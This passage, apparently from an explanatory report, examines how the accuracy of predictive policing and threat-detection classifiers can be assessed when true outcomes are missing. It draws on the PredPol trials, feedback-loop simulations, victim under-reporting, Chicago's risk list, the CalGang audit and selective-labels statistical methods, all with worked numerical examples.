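| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
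| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm caught 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. But its percentages are the share of crimes it predicted, not the share of its forecasts that were correct, so the comparable figure for Plainfield is the 10 per cent of reported crimes that matched a forecast (34 of 336). In the Southwest division, the algorithm chose about 4,680 squares over 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them, so at most 1 per cent of its forecasts were correct. The hit rates were similar in Plainfield, although the developers presented their results as a success and The Markup called the software terrible.

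Both sides in the trial were measured against the same incomplete crime reports, so comparing them is fairer than relying on a single accuracy figure. But the comparison is fair only if victims were equally likely to report a crime whichever side chose the square.

The trial's other finding, that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 per cent, is weaker. Los Angeles officers received the algorithm's squares on some randomly chosen days and the analyst's on others. The 7.4 per cent comes from a regression that found less crime on days when officers spent more minutes in the algorithm's squares, not from a comparison of the two sets of days. Officers patrolled the squares when they had time to spare, and they have more spare time on days when fewer people need them. A quiet day could therefore produce both more patrolling and less crime, even if the patrols had no effect.

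Comparing total crime on the algorithm's days and the analyst's days avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's squares and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. The estimated effect of a minute's patrol was about twice as large in the algorithm's squares, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Drug crime in Oakland

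Checking whether police records show where crime happens requires data from outside the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a national health survey to estimate how many people used illegal drugs in each part of Oakland, California. They combined the survey's data on drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's make-up.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations than in places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although survey estimates of drug use were about the same for both groups.

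PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the study used drug crime because an independent survey existed, and that the study's argument applies to any crime that police record unevenly. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, adds that journalists had uncovered emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company predicted.

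Other critics said the baseline counted drug users where they lived, although people also take drugs elsewhere. HRDAG answers that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors. The remaining third or so include dealing, which may well cluster in a few streets. The survey was also national, so a neighbourhood with unusually heavy drug use for its population would not stand out in the estimates. These weaknesses make the size of the bias uncertain, but they probably cannot explain a 200-fold gap.

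The simulation used no forecasts that PredPol had issued, so it cannot measure the error rate of the company's product. It does show why testing forecasts against arrests can mislead. If officers kept arresting people in the same two areas, the forecasts would match the arrests well, and the test would not count drug users elsewhere as threats or as misses.

### How patrols create the records that confirm a forecast

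Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have 60 records from district A and 40 from district B because officers used to patrol A more.

1. The software estimates that A has 60 per cent of the crime.
2. The force sends its officer to A on 60 per cent of days.
3. The officer finds crime equally often in both districts, so about 60 per cent of the new records come from A.
4. The software adds the new records to its data and again estimates 60 per cent.

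A tester who compares the forecast with the new records will find that they match exactly, even though A has only half the crime. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the forecast shapes the records later used to train and test it.

The loop can also make a small difference much larger. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the process as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a crime record, and its colour stands for a district. Drawing a ball decides where the officer goes that day. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With *n* records from each district and crime rates λ, the chance that the next record comes from district A is:

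*n*_A λ_A / (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B)

A district gains records both from having more crime and from already having more records, which attract more patrols. If officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to district A and 11 per cent of visits to district B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, although a split proportional to those rates would give B 52 per cent. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck, and the software never detects that the rates are equal.

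Lum and Isaac simulated a similar effect in Oakland. When they assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 per cent more crime in the flagged squares, PredPol's algorithm predicted with steadily increasing confidence that crime was concentrated there.

Residents also report crimes, wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. Their formula gives these results for the same two districts, assuming that residents' reports perfectly reflect the crime rates:

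| Weight of crimes that patrols discover | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 6% | 52.5% |
| 0% (the correct share) | 52.4% |

The 6 per cent row is the most realistic for many crimes. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes about 80 per cent of crime reports to victims and witnesses and about 6 per cent to police on the scene. At that share, the loop would hardly matter for burglary, but it could still matter a great deal for drug possession and other offences that officers mostly discover themselves. Police could also discard or reweight some records from heavily patrolled districts, but this type of correction needs its own assumptions.

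Patrols can also lower recorded crime by preventing it. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied real PredPol squares in a large American jurisdiction. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the squares that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares. There was some evidence that they also increased recorded traffic incidents, and that the additional traffic arrests were mainly of Black people. A tester who used crime reports would therefore understate the accuracy of a burglary or robbery forecast that officers had acted on, and overstate the accuracy of a forecast of traffic offences.

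*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with an older method, hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places with many past crimes. Both developed bias through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The simulation treats recorded crimes as the true pattern of crime, so its accuracy scores don't measure how either method handles unrecorded crimes.

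### Can victims' reports replace arrests?

Developers of predictive software say that it relies on crimes reported by victims, not on arrests. This is a good answer to the simplest feedback loop, in which arrests made by patrols lead the software to send more patrols to the same place. But victims' reports still undercount crime in places where people seldom call the police.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others.

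| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who told the police | Reported victims per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Antonio Nariño | 15% | 33% | 5.0 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Usaquén had more crime per resident, but residents of Antonio Nariño would have reported about twice as much to the police.

Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes that matched the survey, deleted the share that victims would not have reported, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. The model predicted only about 20 per cent of the hot spots that Usaquén should have had, but 126 per cent of the correct number in Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported crimes. A place in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A real police force would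 not notice these errors, because it could test the model only against reported crimes.

The simulation had no patrols, so none of this bias came from feedback. The size of the bias may differ in other cities. American victims report crimes more often. In one national survey, 63 per cent of robberies and 61 per cent of aggravated assaults reached the police, though only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults did.

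It is also unclear which American neighbourhoods underreport crime to the police. The Markup cites a federal report in which Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report crimes than white and richer ones. Isaac cites research covering 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely to report them than white victims. An auditor could not safely assume that the bias runs in one direction, so they would need local figures.

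Crime reports are not fully independent of policing either. Isaac describes a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 per cent increase in officers per resident went with a 1.5 per cent increase in the reporting of household thefts. Reporting also depends on trust in the police. After Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have, and a forecast trained on those calls would have shown crime falling.

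*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime records and checks whether an area's reporting pattern differs from that of its peers. An unusual pattern gives an auditor a reason to investigate, but it does not show how many crimes are missing from the records. If victims underreport crime in all the similar areas, none of those areas will stand out.

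### Chicago's list of people

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit further crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on the city's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subjects List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in violence.

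RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the list's 2013 pilot in a study published in 2016. Its researchers compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and looked for any change in the city's murder rate. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or murder, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

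This design measures how being on the list affected people, not how accurate the list was. The comparison group was chosen to have similar risks, so the similar rates of shootings mean that the programme did not protect the people it named, not that their risk was ordinary. The extra arrests show how an accuracy test could go wrong. If a test counted an arrest for a shooting as proof that the list was right, the list would score better whenever officers used it to choose suspects, even if they arrested the wrong people.

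Chicago's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the police department's risk scores were unreliable and that the department had not properly trained officers to use them. The scores could also count arrests against people who had not been convicted. The department had stopped using the scoring models two months earlier.

The economist Sara Heller and colleagues used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict shootings rather than arrests. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk of being shot, about 13 per cent were shot during the next 18 months, roughly 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Being shot is a much better label than being arrested, because a gunshot wound usually comes to the attention of a hospital and the police, whatever officers think of the victim.

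A precision of 13 per cent is meaningful if the aim is to offer help to people in danger, but it cannot validate a list of suspected attackers, because the label records who was shot, not who fired. Many of the people at risk of being shot may also be at risk of shooting someone, but testing that would require records of who fired, and many shootings go unsolved. The model also could not score anyone who was not already in police records.

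### What an audit can check when nobody knows the truth

CalGang is a database that California's police agencies use to share information about suspected gang members. Nobody has a correct list of the state's gang members to compare it with. In 2016 the California State Auditor asked the narrower question of whether the agencies had evidence for what they had entered.

The auditor examined the entries for 100 people at four agencies. For 13 of them, the agencies could not show adequate support for including the person. The 100 files contained 563 reasons for suspicion, such as clothing, tattoos or an admission of membership, and 131 of these (23 per cent) lacked support. Across the whole database, the auditor found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them. For 28 of these people, the recorded reasons included admitting to being a gang member.

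An audit like this can prove that a record breaks the agency's own rules, and sometimes that it is plainly false, but it does not measure precision. Some of the 13 people may have belonged to gangs. Some of the other 87 may not have, since an officer can accurately note that a man wore a red shirt and wrongly conclude that he was in a gang. The audit also does not measure how many gang members were missing from the database.

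The same approach would work for the scorecard that American immigration officers used in 2025 to identify members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The form became public in court filings after the government deported Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. Eight points were enough to classify a person as a member. Officers gave four points for a tattoo they linked to the gang and four for clothing or insignia they linked to it. The form's instructions required officers to consult a supervisor and government lawyers if every point came from symbols or associations.

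An auditor could check whether each man had the tattoo that his form described. But this would not show whether the tattoo indicates membership, and the government published no test of the points or the threshold.

In March 2025, the U.S. government sent 238 Venezuelan men to El Salvador. It said that it had used the Alien Enemies Act for 137 of them and ordinary immigration law for the rest. ProPublica and its partners later reported that, according to the government's own data, only 32 of the 238 had criminal convictions in the United States. This is weak evidence about gang membership, since a person can belong to a gang without having a conviction, or the reverse.

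The journalists also checked the men's names against lists of about 1,400 suspected gang members kept by Venezuelan police and Interpol, and found none of the 238. How much this shows depends on how complete the lists were. If they covered a tenth of all members, and the deported members were as likely as others to be listed, then probably no more than 28 of the 238 belonged to the gang, a precision of at most 12 per cent. If the lists covered only 1 per cent of members, all 238 could have belonged to the gang without any appearing on them. Young men who joined outside Venezuela would also be less likely to be listed.

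Other audits document how widely police use such systems, without measuring their accuracy. Amnesty International UK's 2025 study *Automated Racism* found that at least 32 British police forces had used forecasts about places and 11 had used forecasts about individuals. It argues that the systems repeat racial bias in stop-and-search and other police records. This criticism of the input data would still apply if the forecasts closely matched later arrests.

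| Audit or study | Outcome used | Who records it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Markup, Plainfield | Crime reports | Police, after calls or patrols | Crimes that nobody reported |
| Mohler and colleagues, Los Angeles and Kent | Crime reports | Police, after calls or patrols | Differences in reporting between the chosen squares |
| Lum and Isaac, Oakland | Estimated drug use | People answering a health survey | Local drug markets and use away from home |
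| RAND, Chicago | Shootings, murders and arrests | Police | Whether the people arrested were guilty |
| Heller and colleagues, Chicago | Being shot | Police | Who fired |
| State Auditor, CalGang | Evidence for each entry | Police agencies | Whether the evidence shows membership; members not in the database |
| ProPublica, men deported to El Salvador | Convictions and foreign gang lists | Courts and foreign police | Members with no conviction or listing |

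## What can be estimated when labels exist for only some people?

Agencies usually learn whether someone was a threat or combatant only if they had already singled that person out. Statisticians have studied this problem, called selective labels, mainly with loans, bail and medical tests. Some of their methods give a range for the unknown accuracy figure, while others give a single number but require a further assumption about the people nobody checked.

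Let *Y* be 1 if a person is a threat and 0 if not, and let *X* be the recorded facts about that person, such as travel or phone use. Let *D* be 1 if an earlier decision led somebody to find out *Y*, and 0 if not. A tester has *X* for everyone but *Y* only for people with *D* = 1. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this situation in bail hearings, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him.

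De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) point out that a model trained on such records estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) rather than P(*Y* | *X*), which is what its users want to know. In policing, the model would estimate how likely someone is to be a threat given that an officer already found him suspicious enough to investigate.

### The range without assumptions

The share of threats in a population has two parts:

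P(*Y* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 1) + P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0)

The tester knows the first part, which is the share of people whom somebody investigated and found to be threats. The second part is unknown, but it cannot be below zero or above P(*D* = 0), the share whom nobody investigated. Therefore:

P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 1) ≤ P(*Y* = 1) ≤ P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 1) + P(*D* = 0)

The width of this range equals the share of people nobody investigated. Adding people to the data does not narrow the range unless investigators check a larger share of everyone in it.

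Suppose a classifier flags 500 people in a population of 10,000, and police investigate 400 people, some because of the flag and some for other reasons.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated and found to be a threat | 90 | 10 |
| Investigated and found not to be a threat | 210 | 90 |
| Never investigated | 200 | 9,400 |

Police found 100 threats and left 9,600 people unchecked, so the share of threats lies between 1 and 97 per cent. The same reasoning gives a range for each error rate. The miss rate, for example, is highest if all 200 unchecked people who were flagged are harmless and all 9,400 unchecked people who were not flagged are threats.

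| | Investigated people only | Range with no assumptions | Range if at most 500 people are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 18% to 58% | 18% to 58% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 3% to 99% | 3% to 82% |
| False positive rate | 70% | 2% to 82% | 2% to 4% |

The last column adds a limit on the base rate, because it is implausible that 97 per cent of a population are attackers. This limit leaves little uncertainty about the false positive rate, since most of the 10,000 people must be harmless. It reduces uncertainty about the miss rate much less, because that rate depends on how a few hundred threats are divided between the flagged and the unflagged.

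The ranges also show which further investigations would be useful. Checking the other 200 flagged people would give the exact precision. Checking 200 of the 9,400 unflagged people and finding them all harmless would leave the upper limit for the miss rate at 99 per cent, or at 82 per cent if the limit on the base rate is also applied. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops this idea for the risk of very large losses, ranking missing outcomes by how much uncertainty learning each one would remove relative to its cost.

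### Comparing two classifiers

An agency that only needs to know whether a new rule makes fewer mistakes than the current one can sometimes find out without knowing either rule's error rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) fills in each missing label with the current rule's answer, which favours the current rule as much as possible. If the new rule still makes fewer mistakes, it makes fewer whatever the true labels are.

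Suppose the two rules disagree about 100 people, and police have established the truth about 70 of them. The new rule was right about 55 and the current rule about 15. Even if the current rule was right about all of the other 30, its total would be 45, still fewer than the new rule's 55. People about whom the rules agree do not affect the comparison, because the rules are either both right or both wrong about them.

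Liu and colleagues also consider fairness between two groups, such as ethnic groups. They prove that if the current rule fails a certain test, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in how often the two groups are flagged. Their measure counts a miss and a false positive as equally bad, which an agency may not accept.

The method is less useful when the current rule decides whom police investigate. If police check only the people the rule flags, nobody it clears has a label, and the comparison counts the rule as right about all of them. The agency could then learn that it should stop flagging some people, but not that it should flag anyone new. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not cover such cases, because it requires some labelled threats and some labelled non-threats among every type of person in the data.

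### Assuming that the people investigated are typical

A tester can estimate accuracy as a single number by assuming that investigated people are typical of others with the same records, *X*. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls this assumption *selection on observables* and treats it as a case of data that are "missing at random". The chance of being investigated may depend on *X*, but among people with the same *X* it must not depend on whether they are threats.

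In the example, suppose that 200 of the 500 flagged people had high scores and 300 had low scores.

| | Flagged | Investigated | Threats found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 200 | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Low score | 300 | 150 | 30 | 20% |

Police investigated a larger share of the high scorers, which raises the precision among investigated people to 30 per cent. Applying the rate of threats among investigated people in each group to the whole group gives 80 threats among the high scorers and 60 among the low scorers, or an overall precision of 28 per cent. Testers can get the same result by giving more weight to investigated people from groups that police investigate less often. *Beyond the Training Distribution* combines the two calculations in a *doubly robust* estimate, which remains sound if either the model of threats or the model of who is investigated is correct.

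The assumption could hold at a border if a written rule decides which computer hits officers examine and the officers see nothing else about the passenger. It rarely holds for street searches or arrests, because officers also act on tips, nervous behaviour and personal knowledge that are not in the data. It is even less likely to hold for strikes, because commanders may use live video and informants, and investigators can reach some places much more easily than others. The method also requires that each type of person have some chance of being investigated, so a watchlist office that never examines unflagged travellers cannot use it to estimate how many threats it misses.

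If officers do use outside information, a model can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose police investigate all 1,000 people with suspicious phone records, and 100 of them are threats. Another 9,000 people have ordinary phone records, and 90 of them are threats. Police investigate people in this second group only if an informant names them. Informants name 90 people, of whom 45 are threats.

| Phone records | Threats among all people | Threats among people investigated |
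|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 1% | 50% |

In the police files, people with ordinary phone records are five times as likely to be threats as people with suspicious ones. A model trained on the phone records but not the tips would flag people with ordinary records, and it would score well on a held-out part of the same files.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in medicine. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination. On an index where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among examined patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among patients whom doctors had not tested.

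The likely reason is that doctors send someone with a normal ECG for an invasive examination only if something else is alarming, such as the patient's symptoms. The two scores use different outcomes. For examined patients, the outcome was whether doctors went on to open or bypass a blocked artery, and for untested patients, it was whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days. But models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, so the difference in outcomes probably does not explain the whole drop.

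A further problem arises when a classifier's decisions determine which cases it is later trained on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models where a person's outcome is observed only if their score passes the model's threshold. In one simple example, retraining on the observed cases always favours the largest setting the model allows, even though another setting may suit the whole population better. A watchlist could drift in a similar way if its operators retrain it only on its confirmed hits.

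### Allowing the unchecked people to differ, within limits

A tester need not choose between knowing nothing about unchecked people and assuming that they are just like the others. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set limits on the difference

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 0, *X*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *X*)

and calculate the range of error rates that those limits allow. Suppose police investigate the most suspicious people first. It may then be reasonable to assume that threats are no more common among unchecked people than among checked people with the same flag. In the example of 10,000 people, at most 30 per cent of the 200 unchecked flagged people would be threats, and at most 10 per cent of the 9,400 unchecked others. Precision would lie between 18 and 30 per cent, which is a useful result. The miss rate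 could still be anything from 6 to 91 per cent.

The same calculation can be done in reverse to find how different the unchecked people would have to be for a claim to be false. If an agency says that at least a quarter of the people it flags are threats, at least 35 of the 200 unchecked people, or 17.5 per cent, must be threats. The claim is therefore true unless the rate among unchecked people is more than 12.5 percentage points below the 30 per cent found among checked ones. Rambachan and colleagues report a "breakdown" level of this kind for a credit score, using loan applications to an Australian bank. The score appears more accurate for applicants with higher incomes if hidden differences are ignored, and the breakdown level is the amount of hidden difference at which that gap would disappear.

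Someone still has to justify the limits. A bank can base them on long experience with borrowers, but an intelligence service may have little idea how many threats it has overlooked. Careful attackers also try to look harmless, so threats could be more common in some groups of unchecked people than among those police chose to investigate.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Judges differ in how many defendants they release. A defendant whom one judge detains might have gone free under another, and the court would then have learned whether he returned. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this variation in a method called *contraction*, which works as follows:

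1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900.
2. Choose a stricter judge to compare with the model, such as one who also sees 1,000 defendants but releases 700.
3. Have the model rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and remove the riskiest 200, leaving 700.
4. Count how many of those 700 failed to return to court, and divide by 1,000.

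If 35 of the 700 failed to return, the model's failure rate is 3.5 per cent of all 1,000 people considered. If 50 of the 700 released by the stricter judge failed to return, that judge's rate is 5 per cent of 1,000, so the model did better while releasing the same number of people.

The comparison is fair only if the court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that both judges see the same mix. It cannot test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90 per cent. It also assumes that the model would have detained the same 100 people the lenient judge detained. Suppose instead that the model would have released 20 of them and 680 of the others, and that 34 of the 680 failed to return. Its true number of failures would then be between 34 and 54, so it could be better or worse than the stricter judge, who had 50. Rambachan and colleagues describe contraction as picking one point from the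 range of answers that fit the data.

When officers search cars for weapons, the officer who searches the most cars corresponds to the lenient judge, because a search reveals whether the car held a weapon. If that officer searched 300 cars, a tester could have the model choose 100 of them, count the weapons found in those 100, and compare the count with the number found by an officer who searched only 100 cars. The result would apply only to cars that the busier officer had thought worth searching.

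Random assignment is plausible at a border post where drivers join whichever lane is free, but not for patrol officers who choose their own streets and whom to stop. Police data can still identify the decision-maker. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety*, for instance, includes the officer, the driver and the surroundings in its model of searches. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) cites an application to immigration detention that relied on nearly random assignment of people to prisons with different release rates. Military commanders cover different areas and face different enemies, so their records would seldom permit such a comparison.

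### Combining several decision-makers

Chen and colleagues use all the decision-makers instead of only the most lenient one. If each receives a random set of cases, the true share of threats is the same for all of them, so it must lie inside every decision-maker's worst-case range. For example, if a watchlist office gives 1,000 random files to each of three analysts, the true share of threats must lie inside all three analysts' ranges.

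| | Files investigated | Threats found | Possible share of threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 200 | 70 | 7% to 87% |
| Analyst B | 500 | 120 | 12% to 62% |
| Analyst C | 800 | 110 | 11% to 31% |

Only shares between 12 and 31 per cent fit all three rows. The lower limit comes from analyst B, who found the most threats, and the upper limit comes from analyst C, who left the fewest files unchecked. Chen and colleagues prove that, for people with the same recorded features, no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. Their method also requires that the analysts apply different standards and that an investigation reach the same result whoever carries it out. The second requirement could fail if some analysts are more thorough than others.

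With a stronger assumption, the data give an exact answer. For two analysts, the formula is the difference in the share of threats found, divided by the difference in the share of files investigated. For A and C, this is:

(0.11 − 0.07) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.067

The estimate of 6.7 per cent cannot be right, because analyst C alone found threats in 11 per cent of the files. The formula measures how often the extra files that C investigated contained a threat. This equals the share of all files that contain a threat only if the extra files are as likely to contain one as any other file. Analysts normally start with the most suspicious files, so the extra files are less likely to contain a threat. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption of equal likelihood very strong and often implausible in practice.

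They tested their methods on 10,459 loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the applications those officers would have refused. The method that used ranges predicted better than the one that used the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the formula's assumption. They suggest the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate reliably.

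### Known members and everybody else

Intelligence services often have positive-unlabelled data, such as a list of known members and a large population of unknown status. The simplest way to use such data is to assume that the known members are a random draw from all members.

Suppose an armed group has 2,000 members among 100,000 adults, and a security service has listed 400 of them. Let *s* be 1 for people on the list. Under the assumption, every member has the same chance *c* of being listed, here 400 / 2,000 = 0.2, whatever his rank or habits. If the list contains no mistakes, then:

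P(*s* = 1 | *X*) = *c* × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*)

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(*s* = 1 | *X*) / *c*

The service can estimate P(*s* = 1 | *X*) from its own data. If *c* is 0.2 and 6 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of travel are on the list, then 0.06 / 0.2 = 30 per cent of them are members. But the service cannot normally work out *c* from the list, because a list of 400 names might contain a fifth of 2,000 members or two-fifths of 1,000.

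Known members are seldom a random sample of all members. Commanders and spokesmen are easier to identify because they appear in videos and in other people's messages, while a part-time lookout may leave almost no trace. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes methods that handle this by replacing the constant *c* with a *propensity score*, the chance that a member with given features is on the list. In the survey's example, a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on how much money they have and how severe their symptoms are.

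Suppose 200 of the 2,000 members are prominent, and the classifier works best on people who resemble them.

| | Prominent | Ordinary | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Listed by the service | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Chance of being listed | 80% | 13% | 20% |
| Share the classifier flags | 90% | 20% | 27% |

Testing the classifier on the 400 listed members would give a miss rate of 52 per cent, because it flags 192 of them. Across all 2,000 members it flags only 540, so its true miss rate is 73 per cent. The formula also gives wrong probabilities. If 40 per cent of people with a commander's travel pattern are on the list, dividing by 0.2, the share of all members who are listed, gives a 200 per cent chance of membership. The correct divisor for prominent members is 0.8, which gives 50 per cent. A tester would see that 200 per cent is impossible, but the error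 is harder to notice for a pattern typical of ordinary members. If 2 per cent of people with that pattern are on the list, the formula gives 10 per cent when the right answer is 15.

A membership list captured from the group may be closer to a random sample of members than a list built from surveillance or arrests, but only if it covers more than one unit or town. Arrest records probably over-represent careless members. A list of members killed in strikes would over-represent those the military could already find.

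### Which error rates need the base rate?

With a random sample of known members, a tester can estimate the miss rate as the share the classifier fails to flag. Estimating precision also requires the base rate, which is the share of the population who are members. Suppose a classifier flags 1,500 of 100,000 adults and has a miss rate of 40 per cent. Its precision is 20 per cent if 500 of the adults are members, but only 4 per cent if 100 are.

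| Members in the population | Members flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 40% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 80% | 0.3% |

Because the classifier flags only 1.5 per cent of everyone, the tester can tell that the false positive rate is at most about 1.5 per cent without knowing how many members there are, but precision could be almost anything. SKYNET's test had data of this kind. The reported check of Lavender sampled only flagged people, so it could be used to estimate precision but not the share of members the system missed.

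| What the tester knows | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about a random sample of flagged people | Can be estimated | Needs the base rate | Nearly known if threats are rare |
| A random draw of real threats, and who is flagged | Needs the base rate | Can be estimated | Has a low upper limit if few people are flagged |
| The truth about people an earlier decision singled out | Range only | Range only | Range only |

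### When the action erases the outcome

A court can observe what a defendant does after release, but an agency that detains or kills a suspected attacker prevents the predicted attack. Any labels for future attacks therefore come from people the agency left alone.

Suppose a force watches 1,000 men, kills the 100 with the highest scores and leaves the other 900 alone. Over the next year, 9 of the 900 take part in attacks. If the force detects every attack, it knows that it missed 9 attackers. But anywhere from none to all of the 100 dead men might have attacked, so precision could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the miss rate anything from 8 to 100 per cent. Killing more men, or watching the survivors for longer, would not narrow the range for precision.

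Chance occasionally provides evidence about the people a force flags. If cloud makes a commander call off an attack, the target survives for a reason unrelated to whether he is a threat, and the force can learn from what he does next. It would have to follow him without attacking him later, which it may be unwilling to do, and he may change his behaviour if he learns that he was a target. Detention provides more opportunities to observe flagged people, since the authorities can release them, but time in prison may itself make them more or less likely to attack.

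Doctors face a similar problem when they withdraw life support from patients in a coma, because they can't then observe whether those patients would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses records of 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, or 57 per cent, the outcome is unknown because of treatment decisions or another fatal complication. Without assumptions about those 1,429 patients, the range for the share of all patients who could have recovered is 57 percentage points wide.

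Earlier researchers often counted patients whose doctors stopped treatment as having had no chance of recovery. Models trained on such labels largely learn which patients doctors stopped treating, not which could have recovered. A military that trained a classifier on its own strike records, with unidentified dead men labelled as fighters, would similarly risk teaching it whom the military had tended to attack rather than who was a fighter.

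Three to five medical experts read a case summary for each of the 1,429 patients and judged how likely the patient would have been to wake and leave hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance of recovery to more likely than not. The researchers score a model against real outcomes for patients who have them. For the rest, they measure how closely the model agrees with the experts, whose judgments they do not treat as the truth. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the others. Training the researchers' own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes.

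A security agency could report its results in two parts in the same way, which would at least keep guesses out of its accuracy figure. Its experts' guesses would probably be less reliable than the doctors', because heart specialists have seen how many patients fared on life support, while intelligence analysts have seen few suspected attackers who were identified and then left alone. The analysts might agree because they had the same training or read the same files, and they would have no later outcomes to check their guesses against.

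Membership of an armed group, by contrast, can sometimes be established after a person's death. A captured payroll, the group's own death notices or interviews with relatives may show years later whether a man belonged to it on the day of the strike that killed him. A strike can destroy some of this evidence, and armed groups sometimes claim people who were never members, but investigators can keep looking. If they do not know whether 80 of 100 dead men were members, each man whose status they establish narrows the range for precision by one percentage point. If the label is "would have attacked", the same evidence may show that a man had made plans or built a bomb, but not whether he would have carried out the attack.

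## Can several imperfect sources stand in for the truth?

The methods for selective labels work only if someone has established the truth about at least a few people. Often nobody has, but an agency may hold several opinions about each person, such as an informant's report, an analyst's note and a model's score. If these sources make mistakes independently, a statistician can use how often they agree to estimate how often each one is wrong.

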